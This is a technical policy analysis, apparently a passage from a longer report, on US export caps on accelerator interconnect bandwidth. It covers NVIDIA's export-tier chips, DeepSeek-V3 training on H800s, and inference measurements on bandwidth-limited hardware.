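If a rule measures bandwidth at the edge of the rack instead of the package, the per-chip cap becomes a boundary cap around a pod of 72 accelerators. Such a rule must also limit the size of the pod, as the draft treaty described earlier does.

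BIS already regulates units larger than a package. Since 2022, its supercomputer control has covered machines that reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits within a specified physical volume. Kendler suggested that exporters who knew a customer's computing speed but not its floor space ask BIS for guidance. A harder problem, raised by a commenter on the 2022 rule, is that an operator can quietly expand a computer after the sale with equipment from other suppliers. Unlike packages, racks and boards can be changed after they leave the factory, so a limit at that level needs later inspections.

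An existing export-control entry for whole computers measures bandwidth per link, whereas the 2022 chip test summed every link. The computer entry covers equipment that joins computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link in one direction, so adding links does not bring equipment closer to the threshold. It exempts internal backplanes and buses, which might exclude the copper backplane that carries NVLink inside a rack. Ordinary network switches also fall outside the controls on AI chips, because BIS treats them as telecommunications equipment.

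The memory pool is the hardest boundary to inspect because software can change which processors share memory without any recabling. If a rule capped the size of pools, an operator could have the processors exchange messages over the same links instead of reading one another's memory. The 2026 rule avoids this problem for single chips by counting every connection to DRAM once. Bandwidth to remote memory that a chip reaches over its links counts toward interconnect bandwidth if the exporter has included it there, and otherwise toward total DRAM bandwidth.

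## The record of chips built for export limits

Since 2022, NVIDIA has sold Chinese customers a series of accelerators that stay just below American export thresholds. These chips are the closest thing to a natural experiment on link limits, because each version of the rules restricted something different and NVIDIA changed its products to match. It cut link bandwidth but not computing speed in the A800 and H800, and computing speed but not link bandwidth in the H20.

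### What each chip lost

The table gives peak 16-bit speed in trillions of operations per second, without the speedup from skipping zeros. Link bandwidth is NVLink in both directions unless marked otherwise.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 1.9 TB/s | 600 GB/s | License needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 GB | 1.9 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
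| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | License needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | License needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 21,760 general-purpose cores | 84 GB | 1.4 TB/s | PCIe only | Deliveries planned from early 2027 |

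The reseller Viperatech lists the same figures for the A100 and A800 except for NVLink, and a Lenovo Press product guide confirms that this is the only difference. The H100 in the table is the version for eight-GPU boards. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* also lists a plug-in card with a quarter less computing speed and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

The H20 is less well documented. A forum user who asked NVIDIA for an official data sheet, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to contact the sales team. The H20's figures come from two critics of its sale: the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and Somala, in *Ban the H20*.

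The A800 and H800 are a test of a moderate per-chip cap on interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA reduced their bandwidth more than the 2022 rule required. Including PCIe, as the rule required, the A800 has a total of 464 GB/s and the H800 has 528 GB/s, both below the threshold of 600 GB/s.

The A800 is still a weak test of what a per-chip cap does to training, because training depends on how much link bandwidth a chip has relative to its computing speed. An A100 has 1.9 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth for every trillion operations per second, the A800 has 1.3, and the uncapped H100 has only 0.9. Chinese buyers of the A800 therefore had more bandwidth relative to computing speed than American buyers of the H100. The same 400 GB/s cap was much tighter on the faster H800, which has 0.4, so the H800 is the most likely of these chips to show the cap's effect on training.

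The H20 was limited in computing speed instead of link speed. It has 15% of the H100's computing speed, all of its NVLink bandwidth and more memory bandwidth. Relative to computing speed, its links are fifteen times as fast as the H800's. It takes about seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100, and the fast links make them easier to combine. Link caps are meant to discourage combining chips this way, but the H20's links were not cut, so successful training on H20s would not be evidence that link caps fail.

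The RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card NVIDIA launched in September 2026, may unintentionally provide a stricter test of limits on interconnect bandwidth. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090 gaming card (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). It has no NVLink, so GPUs exchange data over PCIe at up to 128 GB/s in both directions combined, about a third of what the H800's NVLink carries. No export rule required this, since BIS had dropped link speed from its general test in 2023.

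### How quickly the variants appeared

NVIDIA began producing the A800 within weeks of the rule's publication, if not before it. In a November 2022 report carried by The Express Tribune, the company said that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter, which ended in September by the calendar and in October by NVIDIA's financial year. NVIDIA had some warning, because a separate government order had restricted its sales to China and Russia in August.

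Such speed would be hard to achieve with a new die. NVIDIA also said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which would be consistent with links disabled by fuses, but the company did not explain how it enforced the limit. According to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*, the Chinese manufacturers Inspur and H3C were already building servers with A800s that November.

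The H800 followed in March 2023, five months after the rule. It was on the market for about seven months before the US government told NVIDIA on October 23 to stop exporting it. The new rule also covered the A800 because its TPP of 4,992 is slightly above the 4,800 threshold.

NVIDIA's next response, the H20, became public even faster, when SemiAnalysis described it on November 9, 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the new rule. The chip's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of the controls. BIS took a year to replace the test that the A800 and H800 had passed, and the government took about eighteen months to restrict the H20. Buyers could stockpile chips during both periods.

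### How many chips NVIDIA sold

NVIDIA does not publish unit sales for its export-tier chips. In 2022 it estimated that about $400 million in Chinese revenue was at risk in a single quarter, but that figure covers the chips the A800 was meant to replace. Somala writes that Chinese companies built up large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, but does not give numbers.

SemiAnalysis estimated that NVIDIA made more than a million H20s in 2024, and Somala assumes that most of them went to China. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth. IFP divides this by an average price of about $12,000 to get 1.3 million chips, so the figure depends on press reports of both the order and the price. The April 2025 license requirement came before NVIDIA could deliver them all, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge for the stock and commitments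 it had built up for this market.

Later products sold less predictably. In 2025, Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another card NVIDIA had cut down to meet the rules, because they hoped for permission to buy something better. By October 2026, that hope had faded. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million.

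These figures are for orders, and one source expected NVIDIA to deliver 5% to 10% of them, which for the three companies would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, implies only about 60,000 cards for the whole country. The price also shows how scarce chips have become. An RTX PRO 5500 costs nearly as much as an H20 did but has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

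The H200 is the first full-speed data center chip that the US government has reopened to Chinese buyers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule could let those buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories are expected to produce in the same year. They describe the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. That ratio fits computing speed, which is 6.7 times as high on the H200, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher.

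### What buyers did with them

Buyers used chips built for export limits in training as well as inference. IFP writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on NVIDIA chips, mostly H800s and H20s. DeepSeek's H800 cluster is the best-documented case.

The evidence for large-scale training on H20s is weaker and concerns Hunyuan-Large, a Tencent model that reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about as many as DeepSeek-V3. Tencent's page for the model mentions H20s, but its instructions cover only fine-tuning. IFP's summary presents the use of H20s in training as fact, but its detailed discussion says only that Tencent may have used them.

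IFP also tries to estimate the size of Tencent's cluster. The supercomputer control, which bars supplying chips for supercomputers in China, also covers machines that reach 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing speed within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs 74 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 2,700 of them would reach that speed, and IFP estimates that they would fit into 15,000 cubic feet. Training Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 chips would have taken between four and nine months. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months, so IFP infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

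The arithmetic is correct, but Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took. A company that trained for longer, or on a mixture of chips, could have stayed below the limit.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that the three companies buying the RTX PRO 5500 say they plan to use it mainly for inference. NVIDIA told customers to expect the first samples in December 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can check how the cards are used.

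### The dispute over the H20

IFP and Somala both wanted the government to stop H20 sales, arguing that inference has become part of developing frontier models. Reasoning models produce long intermediate text before answering, and producing more of it improves their results. Developers also use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. A chip that is poor at pre-training but somewhat faster than an H100 at some inference work can therefore help a developer catch up.

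The 2025 order looks more alarming by some specifications than by others. IFP calls it more than six times the size of Colossus, the American company xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, then the largest in the world, but this compares only the number of chips. Together, 1.33 million H20s have roughly the same peak 16-bit speed as 200,000 H100s and about eight times the total memory bandwidth.

Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may deliver 60% to 70% of the inference performance of a current one but soon becomes obsolete for training. Each month of delay in restricting an inference chip therefore adds to a stock that stays useful for years, which strengthens the critics' case. IFP adds that NVIDIA could sell everything it made, so making H20s used production capacity that could have supplied American buyers.

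Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. Somala suggests that China could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware if its models were thirty times as efficient. That would happen only if American companies ignored the methods DeepSeek has published. One of those methods, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the KV cache by more than 90%. Somala acknowledges that inference on short and medium-length texts then depends more on arithmetic, where the H20 is weak. The H20's fast memory is still an advantage on very long texts, which reasoning models and agents often need.

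Defenders of the sales are more concerned with what Chinese companies would buy instead. A company that has written its software for NVIDIA's chips has good reason to keep buying them. As long as it does, American firms earn the revenue and the US government can threaten to cut off the supply. A ban sends customers to Huawei, and those customers will adapt their software to Huawei's chips and help find faults in them. NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang has said that the restrictions reduced the company's share of China's market for AI data center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

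The huge orders for the RTX PRO 5500 fit this argument, since Chinese companies evidently still want NVIDIA hardware after years of restrictions. But a shortage could equally explain the orders, because a company that cannot get enough chips of any kind will buy NVIDIA's even if it plans to switch as soon as possible.

Tang and Tran doubt that sales create lasting dependence. They find that the new H200 policy does not appear to have changed China's push to build its own chips and software. They cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. In their view, H200s may serve as a stopgap until domestic production catches up. They also see a drawback to controls, because each added condition can shorten the time American companies keep any influence over Chinese AI.

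Much of the disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they lack customers, American sales take business from Huawei and slow its progress. But if the limit is manufacturing capacity, Huawei sells everything it can make anyway, and imported chips add to China's total. The evidence from 2025 favors the second view. IFP estimated that Huawei had parts for only about a million of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, which reportedly had 60% of the H100's inference performance. Somala reports a production target of 100,000 for that year. The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips is therefore stronger over a longer period, since Huawei might expand its capacity but would still need customers to pay for it.

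Critics objected to the H20 because it was good at inference, even though it was poor at pre-training. A chip with slow links and fast memory would face the same objection. Better engineering cannot resolve that objection, because it concerns whether a rival country should have large amounts of inference capacity at all.

### Limits of the precedent

None of these chips limited the size of a cluster. Viperatech states that a server can hold at most eight A800s, compared with sixteen A100s, but a buyer could still connect any number of servers over an ordinary network. NVIDIA slowed NVLink but not PCIe, which chips usually use to reach network cards. An analyst quoted by ETCentric called the slower links a significant downgrade for data centers with thousands of chips. The analyst was predicting the effect of a per-chip cap, before anyone had published results from such a cluster.

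The only limit on cluster size in this history is the legal limit on supercomputers, which relies on the buyer's cooperation. IFP calculates that the three companies would have had to split their 1.3 million H20s into at least 494 clusters to comply, and considers this unlikely. A fixed set would have enforced this split in hardware.

Chinese companies also had chips without reduced links. They had bought A100s legally before October 2022 and could use them alongside A800s or reserve them for jobs that needed the fastest connections. Restricted chips later reached China by other routes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there.

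Part of their evidence is public. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Some of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical for AI servers. These prices jumped in 2026, so they are weak evidence of what buyers had in 2023, when the A800 and H800 were on sale. Renting is another complication. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes rental abroad as one of China's two routes to NVIDIA computing power, the other being export-compliant cards.

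To isolate the effect of the cap on link bandwidth, someone would have to train the same model on H100s and H800s in otherwise identical clusters, once with standard software and once with software adapted to the slower links. The second comparison would show how much of the lost speed engineers can recover with adapted software.

Statements from the companies do not settle the matter either. IFP believes that Chinese developers would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips, and quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on shipments and never money. He was complaining about access to advanced chips, and the complaint would have been just as reasonable if every H800 had kept its full 900 GB/s.

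## The case of DeepSeek-V3, trained on chips with cut links

The best public evidence on how a per-chip cap affects a large training run comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained a leading model on H800s, whose NVLink bandwidth NVIDIA had cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains which design choices followed from the hardware.

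### The run

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight. This took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The total leaves out all earlier research and test runs.

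Zhao and colleagues put the computation at 250 billion operations per token, which gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. (Rahman's lower figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ matches the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, which leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another.) Llama 3.1 405B took about ten times as many operations.

Each H800 averaged 1,543 tokens per second over the whole run. DeepSeek measured almost the same speed, 1,542, in a separate test on the cluster, so the run apparently lost little time to failures.

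### How DeepSeek fitted the model to the links

An H800 can send 200 GB/s in one direction over NVLink, of which about 160 GB/s is usable in practice. Each of DeepSeek's chips also had its own InfiniBand card, which could send 50 GB/s to other servers. Links inside a server were therefore three to four times as fast as links between servers. With uncut H100s, they would have been about seven times as fast.

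The cap's clearest effect was that DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say was inefficient with so little NVLink bandwidth. Tensor parallelism also saves memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, stored others in 8-bit form, and moved a running average of the parameters to the host processors' memory.

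Instead, DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from, four on each chip, and every token goes to eight of them. If those eight were in eight different servers, the token would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore designed the model to send each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmits the token once to each of these servers, and a chip there passes it on over NVLink to the chips with the right experts. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic.

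Even after the cut, NVLink had bandwidth to spare in this scheme. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can pass it on to 3.2 experts, but with eight experts in four servers it has to reach only two per server on average. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each token could have used 13 experts without adding communication time. Faster NVLink would have helped only if DeepSeek had also lowered the limit of four servers per token. At the H100's bandwidth, a token could go to two servers and reach four experts in each, which would halve the InfiniBand traffic again but leave the model less choice of experts.

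Even with the limit, exchanging tokens between servers took about as long as computing, so communication would have filled half of the time if the two had been done in turn. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, so that a chip always has two pieces of work, one moving forward through the model and one moving back. While the chip computes on one piece, the tokens of the other are sent, so nearly all the communication overlaps with computing. DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the model's parameters, and they had enough memory for this because DeepSeek had spread the experts so widely.

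Moving the data also takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them for communication. These 20 pass tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy data into place and add up the experts' results. While they do this, their fast matrix circuits, the most valuable part of the chip for AI, sit idle.

Finally, DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so the total volume fell by a quarter. Most of the model's multiplications also ran at 8 bits, which changed the training error by less than 0.25% in tests on two smaller models. But 8-bit arithmetic is up to twice as fast, which leaves less computing time to overlap with communication. Zhao and colleagues tried another format for compressing the traffic but abandoned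 it because encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% overhead to an exchange.

### What the cap cost

No controlled comparison exists, since DeepSeek has not published a run of the same model and software on chips with uncut links. It did compare training runs on two layouts of its InfiniBand network, which processed 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens per day, but both used H800s.

The 20 reserved multiprocessors, 15% of the chip's total, give a rough ceiling for one part of the slowdown caused by the cut links. If speed rose in proportion to the units available for computing, getting all 20 back would make training 18% faster and shorten the run from 54 days to 46. But chips with full-speed links would also need some units for communication, since the InfiniBand traffic would still have to reach the right chips.

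The long pipeline may have added to the time lost to slower links. In a training step of 19.9 seconds, chips waited 2.06 seconds for the pipeline to fill and empty. With faster NVLink, DeepSeek could have split part of each layer across two chips (tensor parallelism) and used eight pipeline stages instead of 16. This would cut the waiting time by four sevenths according to the company's formula for DualPipe, saving about 6% of the step, minus any time the tensor parallelism added. Both effects together account for at most a fifth of the chips' time.

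NVIDIA has since trained DeepSeek-V3 on chips with uncut links to benchmark its own software. The next table compares DeepSeek's test with the results in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

| | DeepSeek, H800 | NVIDIA, H100 | NVIDIA, GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,024 | 256 |
| NVLink per chip, both directions | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
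| Chips joined by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Tensor parallelism | None | Two-way, outside the experts | None |
| Text sequences per step | 15,360 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,542 | 1,412 | 4,020 |

The capped chips were 9% faster than the uncapped ones. The gap must come from other differences between the two tests, which differ in too many ways to isolate the cap's effect. DeepSeek wrote its software for this one model and processed nearly twice as much text per step, which leaves the pipeline idle for a smaller share of the time. NVIDIA used general-purpose software that it was still improving, though it made its task easier by forcing an even distribution of tokens among the experts. The comparison still makes a very large slowdown from the cap unlikely. If the cap had halved DeepSeek's speed, its software would have to be more than twice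 as fast as NVIDIA's on uncapped chips.

NVIDIA had the same problem with its H100s that DeepSeek had worked around. The experts were again spread across eight servers, and with standard software the exchange between servers would have taken nearly 50% of each step. NVIDIA solved this by using DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek had released, and by overlapping the exchange with computation. So the main obstacle was the ordinary network between servers, which the export rule did not restrict.

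With the GB200, all 64 chips that share a layer's experts fit within one NVLink network, and NVIDIA no longer had to hide the exchange of data between them behind computation. Each GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the 8-bit computing speed of an H100 but processed 2.8 times as many tokens, about 13% more than the faster arithmetic explains. This gain suggests how much the far better links help, though some of it comes from the GB200's larger memory, which allowed a shorter pipeline.

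A reasonable estimate is that, once the software was finished, DeepSeek lost between almost none and a fifth of its chips' time to the cap. The estimate excludes the engineers' work in writing that software, which DeepSeek has not quantified, and any loss of quality from restricting each token's choice of experts. A company that ran its old software on the new chips would probably have lost more chip time, especially if it relied on tensor parallelism.

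### Did the cap fail?

The cap failed if its purpose was to keep H800s from training a leading model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that the model performed on a par with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time, on a series of benchmarks. The training run was short and stable, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

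The other reading is that the cap makes buyers use more chip time and engineering. Willison (2025) quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that DeepSeek's design decisions made sense only for a company limited to H800s. Thompson thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer such optimizations.

Of DeepSeek-V3's main adaptations, only the decision against tensor parallelism can be traced directly to the cut in NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA also used 8-bit arithmetic and overlapped communication with computation on H100s, whose links were not cut. The mixture-of-experts design makes slow links a bigger problem, because it reduces computation far more than communication. But DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B, which is a good reason to choose the design on any chip.

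The cut links did hinder DeepSeek, but probably only modestly, and they hinder later buyers less because those buyers can use DeepSeek's published software. This supports the US government's decision in 2023 to stop relying on a link threshold of 600 GB/s, which it made more than a year before DeepSeek published its results. A much lower per-chip cap might still work.

The run was also small by the standards of the largest developers. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. If so, the supply of chips limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the chips' links, and nobody knows how the same cap on link speed would have affected a cluster eight times as large. SemiAnalysis estimates in *deepseek debates* that the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s,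 so it may have done some of its preliminary research on chips with full-speed links.

### Little evidence about a boundary cap

DeepSeek had a normal scale-out network. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, as eight-GPU H100 servers usually do, although Zhao and colleagues present the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink. A boundary cap would have removed the InfiniBand links, on which the run depended.

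The model's dimensions show how heavily training used the links between servers. Each token has a list of 7,168 activations. Sending that list to four servers at one byte per entry and getting four results back at two bytes per entry takes 86 KB per layer. With 58 layers of this kind, and the same again on the way back through the model, each token creates up to 10 MB of traffic. At 1,542 tokens per second per chip, that is about 15 GB/s per chip, or 123 GB/s in each direction for a server of eight. Under the 1 MB/s boundary cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, a server would need four weeks to send the data from a single 20-second step.

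A larger pod would allow a better arrangement, because a group of 72 chips can hold all the experts of a layer, as it did in NVIDIA's GB200 test. The traffic leaving the pod would then consist of gradients and the activations passed between pipeline stages. DeepSeek's adaptations do little to reduce either. The DeepSeek-V3 run is evidence that skilled engineers can work around a cut of about half in one kind of link while another stays fast. Training through a connection tens of thousands of times slower is much harder.

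### What has changed since

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor to V3 with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. DeepSeek has dropped one of V3's main adaptations and now lets the model send a token to experts on any number of servers. Instead, it divides the experts into small groups, or waves, and starts computing on one wave while the tokens for the next are still arriving.

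The same paper gives a rule for the bandwidth this requires. An expert performs 6 × *h* × *d* operations on a token, where *h* is the length of the token's list of activations and *d* is the width of the expert. Sending the token and returning the result takes 3 × *h* bytes. Communication can therefore stay hidden as long as the chip performs no more than 2 × *d* operations in the time its link carries one byte. For the larger V4 model, 2 × *d* is 6,144, so each GB/s of bandwidth supports 6.1 trillion operations per second.

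A chip as fast as the H800 would need about 320 GB/s in each direction to run V4's experts at its 8-bit peak. The H100's NVLink provides 450 GB/s and the H800's 200, so on paper the old cap would keep the H800 from reaching that peak. Real programs run well below peak speed and need less bandwidth. V3's narrower experts would need about 480 GB/s by the same rule. DeepSeek thus lowered the bandwidth requirement by a third by widening the experts, and a regulator who sets a per-chip cap has to expect further changes of this kind. Between servers, an InfiniBand card provides 50 GB/s, far less than either chip would need.

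DeepSeek tested the new scheme on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. These results are for running a model, not for pre-training one on Huawei's hardware.

Other Chinese groups have begun to train on Huawei chips, starting with the later stages, known as post-training. In June 2026, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that a team had adjusted all of the model's parameters using 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers full-parameter post-training of the V4 models, on an Ascend SuperPOD, Huawei's system for joining many accelerators with fast links. Post-training can be a tiny part of the total work; for V3, it took 0.2% of the chip-hours. Feng (2026) writes in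 *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in inference but still struggle with training.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company is also helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes a plan to make the Ascend 950 the main training hardware for DeepSeek's next model. If that succeeds, an American rule on link speed will no longer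 limit the company's largest training runs, because Huawei decides how fast its own chips exchange data.

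## Measurements of large-model inference on limited links

DeepSeek also serves its models on H800s, which provides evidence about how the same reduced link bandwidth affects inference. Other results from 2025 and 2026 cover the H20, Huawei's chips and NVIDIA's racks. In most of them, slower links made inference more expensive or less responsive but did not prevent it. The size of the loss depends on the model, the prompt length and especially how fast each user expects an answer.

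### What limits each phase

Users experience prefill as the wait for the first token and decoding as the number of tokens per second after that. Prefill processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the chip uses each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of calculations, and computing speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decoding, each request adds only one token per step, so operators decode many requests together to share each reading of the parameters. A larger batch produces more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for the next token.

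Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H20s, decoding with a batch of 64 requests takes about 11 operations per byte read from memory, while prefill takes around a thousand. An H20 can perform 74 operations at 8 bits in the time it needs to read one byte, and an H100 about 590. Memory bandwidth therefore limits both chips in this decoding example, and the H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters. It matters a great deal in prefill, where 16 H20s at half their peak speed need at least 256 milliseconds to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens, compared with about 38 milliseconds for 16 H100s.

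Links become a third constraint when several chips share a copy of the model. Each exchange between chips takes a fixed startup time plus the time to transfer the data, and a bandwidth cap lengthens only the transfer time.

### When one chip is not enough

Many models no longer need links between GPUs because they fit on one. At four bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 203 GB. Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, point out that it fits on a single AMD MI355X with 85 GB to spare. NVIDIA serves Nemotron 3.5 Super with one Vera Rubin GPU per copy, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The larger DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which is slightly more memory than eight H100s have, though eight H20s can hold it.

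Long texts can take up more memory than the model itself. Zhao and colleagues put the KV cache at 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7, 33 or 52 GB, respectively. A hundred such conversations with Llama would need more than 5 TB.

Operators also spread models over more chips than memory requires. When a layer's experts are spread over many chips, each chip reads fewer parameters per step. Tensor parallelism lets several chips work on the same token, which reduces latency. In Topcu and colleagues' simulations of Llama 3.1 405B, eight chips completed prefill 3.7 times as fast as two chips and decoding 2.8 times as fast.

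A single user who accepts moderate speed needs far less hardware. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026), a local machine that split the work between its CPUs and GPUs ran DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens per second.

### What crosses the links for each token

Suppose eight chips share Llama 3.1 405B through tensor parallelism and combine their results in a ring. With 16,384 activations of two bytes per token, each chip sends

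2 × 7/8 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 57,344 bytes

per all-reduce. With two all-reduces in each of the 126 layers, that makes 14.5 MB per token.

This figure shows why a cap affects the two phases so differently. For an 8,000-token prompt, each chip must send 116 GB, which takes 0.26 seconds at the H100's one-way NVLink speed of 450 GB/s and 0.58 seconds at the H800's 200 GB/s. When the model writes an answer for a single user, moving the data for one token takes 32 microseconds on the H100 and 72 on the H800. But each of the 252 all-reduces also has a startup time, which Liu measured at 33 microseconds on an H20 cluster and puts at about 10 for better-prepared software. Even at 10, the startup times add up to 2.5 milliseconds per token, far more than the 40 microseconds the cap adds.

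Bandwidth matters again when batches are large. For a batch of 64 requests, moving the data for each step takes 2.1 milliseconds on the H100's links and 4.6 milliseconds on the H800's.

For expert parallelism in DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues count nine experts per token, the eight selected ones and one that all tokens use. At one byte per activation on the way out and two on the way back, each layer needs

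7,168 × 9 × (1 + 2) bytes = 194 KB

per token, or about 11 MB over the model's 58 expert layers.

They use this to estimate the highest theoretical speed a user could get if every chip held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time. The exchanges alone would limit decoding to 67 tokens per second with InfiniBand cards at 50 GB/s, and to about 1,200 with links of 900 GB/s between all the chips. By the same formula, links at the speed of the H800's NVLink would allow about 270 if they joined all the chips and not just eight.

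A tight cap on bandwidth across the boundary would rule out such exchanges. Even if one chip had all of the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, each step would take twelve minutes. Pipeline parallelism needs only 33 KB per token between two stages of Llama 3.1 405B, but at 1 MB/s even this would limit the whole pod to about 30 tokens per second.

### Serving on H800s and H20s

DeepSeek runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the smallest prefill group has 32 chips, each holding nine experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes decoding groups of 144 chips. The next table compares this system with others that serve DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models.

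| System | Chips | Requests per chip in decoding | Tokens per second per user | Output tokens per second per decoding chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, H800 | 32 for prefill, 144 for decoding | About 90 | 20 to 22 | 1,850 |
| Ant Group, H20, cheapest service | 16 for prefill, 16 for decoding | 48 | More than 14 | 714 |
| Ant Group, H20, fastest service | 16 for prefill, 16 for decoding | 12 | More than 33 | 423 |
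| LMSYS, H100 | 96 in total | – | – | About 2,790 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 144 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |

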